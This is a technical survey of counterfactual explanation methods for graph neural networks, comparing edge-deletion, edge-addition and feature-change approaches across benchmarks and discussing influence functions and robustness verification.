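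The classical derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the parameters, so there is only one minimum, H is invertible, and the minimum moves smoothly as ε changes. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. The non-convex loss (θ² − 1)², for instance, has minima at −1 and 1. Retraining from another starting point can move θ from one to the other, a change of 2 that has nothing to do with the removed example. Heo and colleagues cite earlier work that found in practice that the outcome of retraining a non-convex model can depend more on the initial parameters than on the removed data. The derivation also assumes that training reaches a minimum, but training often stops before then.

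The first influence functions for graphs avoided the difficulty by using a simpler model. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) derives one for simple graph convolution (SGC), which is essentially a GCN without the non-linear functions between layers. The function estimates how the parameters change when a node or an edge is removed from the training graph, and the paper bounds the error of this estimate for edges. An edge is not itself a training example, but removing one changes the input for every node within reach, so the estimate has to replace the loss on all those nodes at once.

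Heo and colleagues extend the approach to ordinary GNNs by changing the question. They do not ask where training from scratch would end. They ask where the parameters would move if someone fine-tuned the existing model according to three aims:

- keep the model's outputs on the original graph close to what they were;
- keep the parameters close to what they were;
- lower the loss on the edited graph and raise it on the original one.

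To solve this problem they replace the Hessian with

G = Jᵀ H_out J + λI.

J describes how the outputs change with the parameters, and H_out contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters. The first part of G therefore has no negative curvature, and adding the positive number λ along the diagonal makes G invertible. The method needs the loss to be convex only in the outputs.

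The full estimate for deleting an edge is the change due to the new parameters plus the change due to the missing messages. In the small example with θ, the first is +2 and the second is −2, so they cancel. On the Cora citation network, Heo and colleagues found that the two changes were similar in size but only weakly correlated. An edge's effect on the fixed model therefore poorly predicts its effect through retraining.

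Heo and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.95 between predicted and actual effects on a four-layer GCN, but they obtained the "actual" effects by fine-tuning the original model on their own three-part objective, not by ordinary retraining. The correlation shows that the formula approximates that objective well. For the older method, whose correlations were far lower, they retrained on the edited graph from the original initial parameters, so the two methods were tested against different targets. For two other architectures, GAT and ChebNet, the new method's correlations were consistently above 0.8.

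Another of their experiments does use ordinary training. They made the edge edits that their method predicted would most reduce the validation loss, then trained and tested a GCN on the edited graph. Accuracy rose on three citation networks, from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on CiteSeer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on PubMed. Edits chosen by the older method did not improve accuracy. The gains suggest that the estimates hold to some extent under real retraining, but the gains are small, and the one on PubMed is smaller than the variation between runs.

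The estimates also become less accurate as the number of edits grows. Besides larger shifts in the parameters, double counting may contribute, because the formula adds the gradients of the edited edges and two of these edges may lie on the same path. The tests with many simultaneous edits only inserted edges, so they show little about how well the method would predict the effect of deleting a group of edges.

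Influence functions need a training loss that is convex in the parameters. SGC's loss meets this condition when the graph is fixed, but a two-layer SGC multiplies a signal by the weight of every edge it crosses, so with fixed parameters its output is in general not convex in the edge weights. A model can therefore be ideal for estimating the effect of retraining even if removing several edges together has a different effect from the sum of removing each one separately.

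## How often removing top-ranked edges changes the prediction

One can test the counterfactual claim directly by deleting the edges that an explanation method ranks highest, rerunning the GNN and counting how often the prediction changes. Lucic and colleagues did this with GNNExplainer, a baseline for their own method, CF-GNNExplainer. The flip rates below are one minus the "fidelity" in their tables.

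### How CF-GNNExplainer searches for a flip

CF-GNNExplainer assigns a number, initially 1, to every edge in the target node's neighbourhood. It keeps an edge if the sigmoid of that number is at least 0.5, so it removes the edge when the number falls below zero. In an undirected graph, both directions of an edge share one number, so the method removes them together.

Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimise

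loss = L_pred + β × (number of edges removed).

If p is the probability of the original class after the deletion, L_pred equals log p while the GNN still predicts that class, and 0 once it predicts another. Before a flip, the updates lower p by deleting edges that support the class. After a flip, only the size term remains, so the updates restore deleted edges. The prediction can therefore flip several times during the search, and the method returns the smallest deletion that flipped it. Lucic and colleagues ran 500 steps with β = 0.5.

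The updates follow gradients, which are themselves influence scores. Unlike a simple gradient ranking, CF-GNNExplainer recomputes the gradients as the edges change.

| Dataset | Nodes flipped | Average edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 94% |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 96% |

Accuracy here is measured only on nodes that the GNN predicts to be in a motif, and a deletion counts as correct if it removes only motif edges. One passage in the paper names GNNExplainer as the method with the smallest deletions. Lučić (2022) corrects this to CF-GNNExplainer in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*.

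A random baseline changed the prediction for every node on all three datasets. A deletion counterfactual therefore existed for each node, and CF-GNNExplainer's search failed to find one for 39% of nodes on BA-Shapes. Like CF-GNNExplainer, the baseline rounded a number for each edge to decide whether to delete it, and kept the smallest deletion that changed the prediction. But it drew those numbers at random between −1 and 1, so each try deleted about half of the neighbourhood. The smallest deletions it found averaged 4.7 edges on Tree-Cycles and 503 on BA-Shapes, where half the neighbourhood is about 553 edges. The BA-Shapes comparison is therefore weak evidence about the value of gradients, because the random search had almost no chance of trying a small deletion.

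Another baseline deleted all the edges attached to the target node. On Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this did not change the prediction for any node that the GCNs had classified as in a motif. The GCNs evidently predict "in a motif" for an isolated node, so deleting all of a node's edges can leave its prediction unchanged even when deleting one or two well-chosen edges would change it.

### Deleting GNNExplainer's top edges

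Lucic and colleagues deleted between one and five of GNNExplainer's top-ranked edges, and then as many top-ranked edges as the planted motif contains (6 on Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes, 12 on Tree-Grid). The table gives the share of nodes whose prediction changed.

| Edges removed | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 49% | 15% |
| 3 | 44% | 54% | 17% |
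| 4 | 42% | 58% | 17% |
| 5 | 43% | 60% | 19% |
| size of the motif | 45% | 65% | 18% |

Removing GNNExplainer's top two edges changed the prediction for about half as many Tree-Cycles nodes as removing the edges CF-GNNExplainer selected, an average of 2.09 edges per node. The gap was wider on BA-Shapes, and removing more of GNNExplainer's edges barely narrowed it. On Tree-Cycles, the share of changed predictions fell slightly when a fourth edge was removed, so some predictions must have changed back.

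This is strong evidence against reading GNNExplainer's masks as counterfactuals on these networks, but the comparison favours CF-GNNExplainer in two ways. First, CF-GNNExplainer chooses an explanation size for each node and can try up to 500 deletions, whereas GNNExplainer is tested once at each size. A more even test would delete GNNExplainer's edges one by one in order of rank and stop at the first flip. That would flip at least as many nodes as the best row in the table, and probably more, since different nodes may flip at different sizes. Second, CF-GNNExplainer optimises for flips, so one would expect it to win a test that counts them, which is why Lucic and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

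GNNExplainer also ranked the edges poorly. Its top edge lay inside the motif for only 61% of the motif nodes on Tree-Cycles and 52% on BA-Shapes. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because GNNExplainer missed the influential edges, rather than because deleting them has no effect. Ranking edges by the measured effect of removing them would avoid this problem. In a two-class task such as Tree-Cycles, if removing any single edge can flip the prediction, removing the edge with the largest effect will flip it.

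Later reruns of CF-GNNExplainer suggest that removing a single edge can often change the prediction. The table shows the share of nodes whose prediction changed, with the average number of edges removed in brackets.

| Dataset | Lucic and colleagues | Kosan and colleagues | Villia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% (2.09) | 50% (1.03) | 39% (1.00) |
| Tree-Grid | 93% (1.47) | 91% (1.42) | not tested |
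| BA-Shapes | 61% (2.39) | 63% (1.37) | 100% (1.10) |

An average deletion of 1.10 edges means that at least 90% of deletions removed only one edge, since the rest removed two or more. In the BA-Shapes network that Villia and colleagues trained, testing each nearby edge on its own would therefore have found one whose removal flips the prediction for at least 90% of the nodes. In Lucic and colleagues' network, removing GNNExplainer's top-ranked edge flipped the prediction for 10%. The networks differ, but the contrast suggests that removing a single edge can flip a prediction even when the mask doesn't rank that edge first.

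The reruns also show that a single flip rate is weak evidence of a method's quality. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer's rate ranges from 39% to 79% in this table, while Tan and colleagues measured 100% for both CF-GNNExplainer and GNNExplainer. Methods' edge rankings can be compared fairly only on the same trained network, with the same test nodes and explanation sizes.

### Top-ranked edges in real graphs

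Kosan and colleagues' benchmark, GNNX-BENCH, covers more methods and real datasets. It includes five explainers that look for influential or sufficient subgraphs: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer and GEM. TAGExplainer trains without reference to a particular task, and GEM scores edges by their causal contribution. The benchmark also runs CF² and RCExplainer with their settings changed to look only for sufficient subgraphs. For all seven methods, Kosan and colleagues deleted the top one to ten edges and counted how many predictions changed, a measure they call necessity.

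They report that necessity is low but rises as more edges are removed. The table gives the approximate top of the range in their plots, alongside the flip rate of RCExplainer in its counterfactual setting, where it deleted about one edge.

| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Best of the seven, up to ten edges removed | RCExplainer set to flip, about one edge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 20 | 80% | 60% |
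| Mutagenicity | 31 | 50% | 60% |
| AIDS | 16 | 50% | 9% |
| NCI1 | 32 | 45% | not tested |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 20% | 28% |
| Proteins | 73 | 8% | 4% |

On Mutagenicity and IMDB-B, one edge from a method that optimises for flips did more than ten edges from the best of the others. This is better evidence than a comparison at equal size, because the winner removed far less. On Mutag, AIDS and Proteins, the larger deletions flipped more predictions, as one might expect. (The comparison is not exact, since the necessity results cover whole datasets and the RCExplainer results only test graphs.)

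Kosan and colleagues attribute the low necessity on Proteins and IMDB-B to the size of the graphs. They also suggest that it is low because these methods do not optimise the graph left after removal. Ten edges are half of those in an average Mutag molecule but only a tenth of those in an average IMDB-B network, so the high rate on Mutag comes partly from destroying much of the molecule. The plots do not include random deletions of the same size, which would show how much of the rate is due to the ranking.

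The type of GNN matters as much as the dataset. Kosan and colleagues ran RCExplainer in its counterfactual setting on four architectures, and it again deleted one or two edges on average. These are the shares of predictions flipped:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 60% | 62% | 40% | 41% |
| Proteins | 4% | 12% | 70% | 54% |
| IMDB-B | 28% | 11% | 46% | 61% |
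| AIDS | 9% | 90% | 7% | 14% |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10% | 20% | 44% | 80% |

All four classifiers for Proteins have a test accuracy of about 84%, but their flip rates range from 4% to 70%. A GNN's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily a small deletion can change its predictions. The type of layer alone cannot explain the pattern either, because no architecture is the easiest to flip in every case.

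Many of these flips come from unusual graphs. Molecules rarely consist of separate pieces, and Kosan and colleagues expected about 233 of the Mutagenicity molecules that RCExplainer edited to be connected, but only 70 were. A single deleted bond had usually split the molecule, and the split may have caused some of the flips. The researchers also showed edits to several chemists, who preferred a three-bond deletion by CF² that removed a whole NO2 group to a one-bond deletion by RCExplainer. Both deletions flipped the prediction.

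### Stable rankings and stable flips

If two runs of an explainer select different edges, a user cannot tell which set to delete. On Mutagenicity, the edges GNNExplainer selects in different runs have a Jaccard similarity of 0.46. Two random sets of ten bonds in a molecule with 31 bonds would share about three, giving a similarity of about 0.19, so GNNExplainer is clearly more consistent than chance but far from reproducible.

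Kosan and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's explanations for a GCN with its explanations for other architectures on Mutagenicity and found a similarity of 0.42 to 0.43. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than changing the random seed. For RCExplainer in its sufficiency setting, similarity was at least 0.71 between seeds but 0.46 to 0.56 across architectures. The edges that matter for one GNN may therefore be the wrong ones to delete for another, even when both learned the same task.

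For counterfactual methods, Kosan and colleagues measured stability by comparing the edited graphs, not the deleted edges, so similarity can be high even when runs delete different edges. If two runs each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the remaining graphs still share 29 of the 31, a similarity of 0.94. Counterfactual methods score much higher for stability in the benchmark, with similarities of 0.96 to 0.98 for RCExplainer on Mutagenicity, but a score of 0.96 is compatible with the runs disagreeing on most molecules.

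The flip rate was stable on Mutagenicity, at 59% to 60% for three seeds. On Mutag it was 60%, 40% and 45%, but the test set has only about 19 molecules, so each molecule changes the rate by about five percentage points. Randomly changing the features of 10% of the atoms had little effect on Mutagenicity, where RCExplainer still flipped 57% of predictions. On Mutag, the same change reduced the rate to zero.

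### Flips, size and the motif

The September 2026 comparative study by Villia and colleagues reports flip rates separately from drops in probability, and a high flip rate does not imply a large drop. On the Cora citation network, which has seven classes, CF-GNNExplainer flipped the prediction for every node tested, with an average drop of only 0.137. It flipped predictions much less often on Tree-Cycles, but those flips came with drops close to 1.

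For graph classification, the study compares five explainers and a random search that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions. Of the explainers, only CF² is limited to deletions. GCFExplainer uses random walks, D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, RSGG-CE uses a generative adversarial network, and GIST uses a form of style transfer. The table shows results on BA-2motifs, whose graphs have about 25 edges.

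| Method | Graphs flipped | Average edits | Minimality | Edits that touch the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 60% |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 0.55 | 45% |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.5 | 0.73 | 32% |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 0.40 | 44% |
| CF² | 79% | 5.1 | 0.38 | 59% |
| GIST | 57% | 29.6 | 0.46 | 27% |

For every graph, the random search found a one-edge edit that flips the prediction. All the specialised methods used more edits, and two of them made more edits than the average graph has edges. However, 40% of the random search's edits did not touch the motif, which alone determines the correct label, so a one-edge edit can change the prediction without changing the true class.

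CF-GNNExplainer has the same problem on Tree-Cycles. All its deletions there were single edges, but for nodes in a ring, only 59% of the deleted edges touched the ring. Lucic and colleagues had measured 94% with a stricter criterion, which required the edge to lie inside the ring, and had used this accuracy to argue that their counterfactuals are informative and not adversarial. The rerun weakens that argument, at least for the network in the new study.

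No method was best on every measure. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, GCFExplainer flipped all predictions but needed 16.8 edits on average. CF² needed only 2.05 edits but flipped just 22% of predictions. Its flip rate was even lower on two datasets of sentences represented as graphs, at 1% on Twitter and 6% on Graph-SST5. CF-GNNExplainer did much better at node classification on real data. It flipped the prediction for every tested node in the citation networks Cora and PubMed, with fewer than three deletions on average. But its minimality on Cora was only 0.066, so nearly any part of a typical deletion would also have flipped the prediction.

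### Influence as a first guess

Even if the top-ranked edges do not form a counterfactual, they might be a good place to look for one. DR-CFGNN, the method in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026), first runs SubgraphX to find an influential subgraph. It then repeatedly samples a few edges to delete, only from that subgraph, and can add edges that a separate model predicts are likely. It runs the GNN on each edited graph, keeps the graphs that flip the prediction, and ranks them by the drop in probability multiplied by a weight that falls as the number of edits grows.

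On BA-2motifs, SubgraphX limited the deletions to six of the 25 nodes. Four variants of DR-CFGNN flipped between 87% and 93% of predictions with 1.3 to 1.5 edits on average, and about 90% of these edits touched the motif. The random search flipped more predictions with fewer edits, but only 60% of its edits touched the motif. Starting from an influential subgraph therefore seems to do more to direct edits to the motif than to increase the number of flips. The model that proposes additions may also contribute to this, because the edges it proposes tend to lie near the motif.

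The results on real data were mixed:

| Dataset | Flipped by DR-CFGNN | Average edits | Flipped by random search | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 81% | 3.0 | 65% | 1.6 |
| Twitter | 42% | 4.5 | 44% | 1.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 48% | 3.6 | 54% | 1.4 |

These figures are for the basic variant, and the random search sometimes ran out of time. On BBBP, DR-CFGNN could also make up to five deletions and five additions, while the random search stopped at two of each, so DR-CFGNN's lead on that dataset may come from its larger edits.

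Computing the first guess was also slow. SubgraphX took 55 seconds per molecule on BBBP and the rest of DR-CFGNN took another 6, compared with 43 seconds for the random search. On BA-2motifs, SubgraphX alone took 33 seconds per graph, while the random search took 0.2. DR-CFGNN does not depend on SubgraphX, so a faster influence score could change this comparison.

All four variants in the paper use SubgraphX. They differ in whether they first remove unlikely edges from the graph and whether they target a specific new class, so the experiments do not show how much starting from influential edges helps. Measuring this would require running the same sampler the same number of times on the influential subgraph, the whole graph and a random subgraph of the same size as the influential one.

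Villia and colleagues also ran an experiment using only deletions. On Mutag₀, the set of molecules on which Tan and colleagues tested CF², deleting one edge inside the SubgraphX subgraph was enough to flip every mutagenic prediction, and the probability fell by 0.78 on average. This is an excellent result for deletion but weaker evidence about influence, because the subgraph could contain 20 nodes and an average molecule has about 30, so the search excluded only a third of a typical molecule. The result also suggests that the 15-edge explanations of CF² on the same dataset were much larger than a flip requires, although the two studies used different GNNs.

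### Where deleting the top edges works

Deleting top-ranked edges flips predictions most reliably in small graphs where one short pattern contains the evidence. Results vary between studies even for small molecules. Removing GNNExplainer's explanations flipped most predictions in Tan and colleagues' tests on NCI1 and Mutag₀, but fewer than a fifth in Chen and colleagues' test on MUTAG.

Removing a few top-ranked edges changes the fewest predictions when those edges are a small part of the evidence. Removing GNNExplainer's top six edges flipped the predictions for 18% of nodes on BA-Shapes, whose neighbourhoods contain more than a thousand edges. In GNNX-BENCH, none of the seven explainers flipped as many as 10% of GCN predictions on Proteins by removing ten edges. But RCExplainer flipped 70% of a GIN's predictions on the same dataset by deleting about one edge, so the dataset alone does not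 explain the low rate.

Removing top-ranked edges probably changes the prediction more often on the synthetic benchmarks than it would in many applications, because the benchmarks' motifs are short and seldom duplicated. Redundant evidence in real graphs could be one reason CF² flips 79% of predictions on BA-2motifs but almost none on the sentence graphs. Redundancy may not be the main cause, because the datasets also differ in the number of classes and in how well the GNN learned the task. Its test accuracy is 98% on BA-2motifs and about 50% on Graph-SST5.

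## Predictions that deleting edges cannot change

Some predictions depend on what a graph lacks. No ranking of the existing edges, however good, then contains a deletion counterfactual. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, give an example from Loan-Decision, a synthetic social network of 1,000 loan applicants. The rule is

approve if income > 5 and number of connections > 3.

Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model refuses the loan. Deleting any of her edges leaves her with fewer connections, and the model still refuses. Adding one suitable edge gives her four connections and flips the prediction.

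In an additive model, we can state exactly when deletion is powerless. Suppose the class score is a constant b plus a fixed contribution from each edge, and the prediction holds while the score is above 0. The most damaging deletion removes every edge with a positive contribution and keeps the others. No deletion flips the prediction if and only if

b + (sum of the negative contributions) > 0.

With b = 1 and edges contributing +2, +1 and −0.5, the lowest score any deletion can reach is 0.5, so no deletion can change the prediction. The one-layer model in which deleting GNNExplainer's edges always worked has no constant term, so it can never meet this condition. In a real GNN, the target node's own features can serve as b.

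Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for a node whose neighbours all support its class. If b plus the smallest contribution is positive, no deletion that leaves at least one neighbour can flip the prediction. For example, if b is −0.5 and three neighbours contribute 1 each, the score is 2.5. Flipping the prediction by deletion requires removing all three edges, but adding two edges that each lower the score by 2 also flips it. The proof leaves out degree normalisation and attention, so it does not apply directly to GCN or GAT.

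Running a GNN on the graph with all edges removed is a useful first check for any model. If the prediction changes, removing every edge is a deletion counterfactual, although a much smaller deletion may also change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, deleting only some of the edges may still change it, unless the model is monotone.

### Adding edges and changing features

*Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (Verma, Medya and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for additions with a node just outside a motif. Adding one edge can make the node part of the motif, but no deletion can. The paper's method, INDUCE, uses reinforcement learning to choose edits one at a time. At each step, a small neural network scores every possible deletion near the target node and every possible new edge from the target to a nearby node. INDUCE stops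 when the prediction flips or after 15 edits.

INDUCE can learn one policy for many nodes or a separate policy for each node. The table gives the share of predictions it flipped, with and without edge additions.

| Version | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared policy, additions and deletions | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| shared policy, deletions only | 64% | 84% | 59% |
| one policy per node, additions and deletions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
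| one policy per node, deletions only | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Edge additions seem essential when all nodes share one policy, but they make little difference when each node has its own. Most of the nodes that the shared policy failed to flip without additions therefore did have deletion counterfactuals. All the test nodes were inside motifs, which deletions can break, so these results do not measure how much additions help nodes outside a motif. For those nodes, Verma and colleagues give only individual examples, such as a Tree-Cycles node that flipped when a new edge made it part of a six-node ring.

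ATEX-CF gets its candidate additions from GOttack, an adversarial attack that proposes new edges likely to cause a misclassification. Its candidate deletions are the existing edges near the target node. The method learns a number between −1 and 1 for each candidate, adds an edge if its number is above 0.5, deletes one if its number is below −0.5, and makes at most five edits. The loss rewards changing the prediction and penalises the number of edits and their implausibility. A final step undoes each edit in turn and restores it only if the changed prediction depends on it.

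Zhang and colleagues compared ATEX-CF with five methods that can only delete edges. The table shows the share of nodes whose GCN prediction each method flipped, and the average number of edits in ATEX-CF's successful explanations.

| Dataset | Best deletion-only method | ATEX-CF | Edges added | Edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49% | 72% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Chameleon (linked web pages) | 39% | 84% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
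| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 64% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Loan-Decision | 45% | 68% | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| BA-Shapes | 73% | 83% | 1.21 | 0.03 |
| Tree-Cycles | 53% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The gains are large on the real networks, but they combine the effect of additions with that of a different search. Penalizing additions so heavily that ATEX-CF stops using them isolates their effect better, and lowers its flip rate on Cora from 69% to 43%. Allowing 20 deletions instead of five leaves the rate at about the same level, 42%. Deletion alone can do better than this, though, since CF-GNNExplainer flipped 49% on Cora with at most five deletions.

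Zhang and colleagues also tested influence rankings more fairly than by deleting a fixed number of edges. They deleted the top-ranked edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer in order, up to five, and stopped at the first flip. On BA-Shapes, this flipped 65% and 73% of predictions, compared with 64% for CF-GNNExplainer. But on Cora the two rankings flipped only 22% and 14%, and on Chameleon 1% each, compared with 49% and 39% for CF-GNNExplainer. Since deletion could flip many more of these predictions, most of the rankings' failures on real networks were not due to missing edges.

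XPlore, the method in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, extends CF-GNNExplainer to edge additions and feature changes. CF-GNNExplainer only multiplies the entries of the adjacency matrix, so a missing edge stays at 0 and its gradient is also 0. XPlore learns the adjacency matrix directly, starting from the original with a little noise, so gradient descent can create an edge between any two nodes. A second learned matrix rescales the node features.

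The experiments cover 13 real and five synthetic datasets for graph classification. XPlore had the highest flip rate, or tied for it, on 17 of the 18. A version that edits only edges helps to separate the two extensions:

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore, edges only | XPlore, edges and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| BZR (molecules) | 19.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
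| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

The ability to add edges accounts for nearly all of the gain on BZR but almost none on PROTEINS and AIDS, where the gain comes from changing features. XPlore's edits can also be huge. On Tree-Cycles, they averaged 2.7 times the number of structural elements in the original graph, so the method must have added far more edges than it deleted. An explanation with that many edits is very different in kind from Alice's single missing connection.

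The loan rule also depends on a feature, income. An applicant with an income of 4 and five connections fails the income condition, so neither adding nor deleting edges can help. *COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) addresses such cases by combining edge deletions with feature changes. A weight in the loss balances the two, and each feature must stay between a lower and an upper bound.

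### Edges that nobody can add

An added edge may be implausible or impossible. Alice could get a loan by befriending a billionaire, but that is useless advice, and an old paper cannot cite a newer one. Zhang and colleagues respond with a plausibility penalty that has two parts. One adds up each node's relative change in degree,

|new degree − old degree| / (1 + old degree),

and the other adds up the changes in clustering.

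The degree term favours connecting Alice to the billionaire over connecting her to a peer. A new edge between Alice and a peer with three connections adds a penalty of 1/4 for each of them, or 0.5 in total, while an edge to a billionaire with 999 connections adds 1/4 + 1/1000, or about 0.25. The clustering term does not measure who could plausibly meet whom. ATEX-CF scores 0.75 for plausibility on Cora, compared with 0.13 for the attack Nettack, but the score uses the same two terms that the method minimises in training.

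Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these general measures miss constraints such as the order in which papers appeared. They also let users penalize additions more than deletions, or effectively forbid them, though fewer predictions then flip. INDUCE can restrict edits to a list of permitted node pairs, which is more direct if someone can supply the list. *Beyond Edge Deletion* warns that XPlore may break the rules of chemistry because it has no domain knowledge. The paper reports that the embeddings of XPlore's graphs remain relatively similar to those of the originals, but acknowledges that unfamiliar graphs are still a problem.

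Even if Alice cannot make a new connection, the added edge correctly shows that the model refused the loan because three connections were too few. But adding an edge can also change a prediction by triggering an error in the model. In one Tree-Cycles example from Verma and colleagues, a new edge changed a node's prediction to "not in a ring" even though the node was still in its ring.

### No counterfactual found, or none to find

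A deletion method can fail because no deletion flips the prediction or because its search missed one that does. On Cora, CF-GNNExplainer found no counterfactual for 226 of 280 correctly classified nodes. This shows only that the search failed for those nodes, though Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that deletion counterfactuals are infeasible for many nodes. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, the same method flipped the prediction for every node tested on Cora, but with a different trained network.

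In the INDUCE experiments, CF-GNNExplainer failed for 49% of the Tree-Cycles nodes, yet random deletions flipped the predictions for all of them. Random deletions had done the same in the tests by Lucic and colleagues.

Inferring what a model can do from the rule behind its labels is also risky. In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, the Tree-Cycles task is to tell trees from graphs with cycles, and CF-GNNExplainer flipped predictions only for the trees. One would expect the opposite, because deleting edges can break a cycle but cannot create one.

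The results for CF² suggest why. It flipped the prediction for the same share of graphs, 50.04%, and its edits changed 0.491 of each graph's structural elements. In a tree with 28 nodes, the 27 edges make up 0.491 of the 55 elements, so CF² probably deleted every edge. The GCN apparently predicts "cycle" for a graph with no edges. Similarly, a GNN trained on the loan data might approve Alice after a deletion, even though the rule would not.

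### Proving that no small deletion works

The simplest way to prove that no deletion changes a prediction is to try them all. A graph with 30 edges has 30 single deletions, 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and 142,506 sets of five. If one run of the GNN takes a millisecond, testing every set of up to five edges takes about three minutes, and testing all of the roughly one billion sets takes about 12 days.

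Testing every possible deletion is therefore practical only for small neighbourhoods. An average Tree-Cycles neighbourhood has 19 edges and about 524,000 possible deletions, which would take nine minutes to test. An average BA-Shapes neighbourhood has 1,106 edges. Testing its sets of three edges, of which there are about 225 million, would take 62 hours, and testing all the sets of five would take more than 400 years.

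A robustness certificate can prove, without testing each permitted deletion, that none of them changes the prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, calculate the worst-case margin, which is the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over another class after any permitted edit. If this margin is positive for every other class, no permitted edit changes the prediction. When the only permitted edits are removals of existing edges, the certificate therefore proves that none of them yields a counterfactual.

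Their method applies to models whose output is linear in personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at the target node and repeatedly either follows a random edge or jumps back to the start. A node's personalised PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there. The model scores every node from that node's own features, then averages the scores, weighting each by the node's personalised PageRank.

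Suppose the target has two neighbours, B and C, with no other edges, and the walker follows an edge with probability 0.8. The walker spends 5/9 of the time at the target and 2/9 at each neighbour. If the predicted class leads by 1 at the target, −1 at B and 2 at C, its overall lead is

5/9 × 1 + 2/9 × (−1) + 2/9 × 2 = 7/9.

No deletion of the edges to B and C can flip the prediction. If only the edge to C is deleted, the walker spends 4/9 of its time at B, which reduces the lead to 1/9. Deleting only the edge to B raises the lead. Deleting both edges leaves only the target, which favours the predicted class.

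In larger graphs, the number of possible deletions still grows exponentially, but the linear form can make it unnecessary to check them all. With a limit on edits per node, Bojchevski and Günnemann find the exact worst case in polynomial time by repeatedly choosing the most damaging edits at each node. A limit on the total number of edits makes the problem NP-hard, so they calculate a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound still proves that the prediction cannot change within the limit, but a negative one is inconclusive. The exact method can also help with a total limit of k, because any set of k deletions includes at most k at each node. If no choice of up to k deletions per node flips the prediction, no set of k in total does either. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the approach to different costs for adding and deleting edges.

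Ordinary message-passing GNNs apply non-linear functions between layers, so they need another method. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced GNNEV, which handles ReLU networks that combine messages by sum, maximum or mean. GNNEV gives each edge a yes-or-no variable for whether it is deleted and writes the GNN's calculations as constraints on these variables. It also requires that the number of deletions stay within the limit and that another class score at least as high as the predicted one.

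If a solver proves that no solution exists, no deletion within the limit flips the prediction. Any solution it finds is a deletion that flips the prediction or at least produces a tie. With mean aggregation, the constraints recompute the number of neighbours, so the proof applies to structural deletion. To reduce computation, GNNEV processes the network layer by layer and narrows the range of each value. Liu and colleagues tested it on citation networks, fraud data and molecules, and found that it outperformed an earlier exact verifier, SCIP-MPNN, on node classification. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so it is most practical for small neighbourhoods and few deletions.

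Approximate verifiers typically replace a network's non-convex constraints with looser convex ones because the resulting problem is much easier to solve. But the looser problem may have a solution that no deletion can produce, in which case the verifier cannot determine whether a deletion counterfactual exists.
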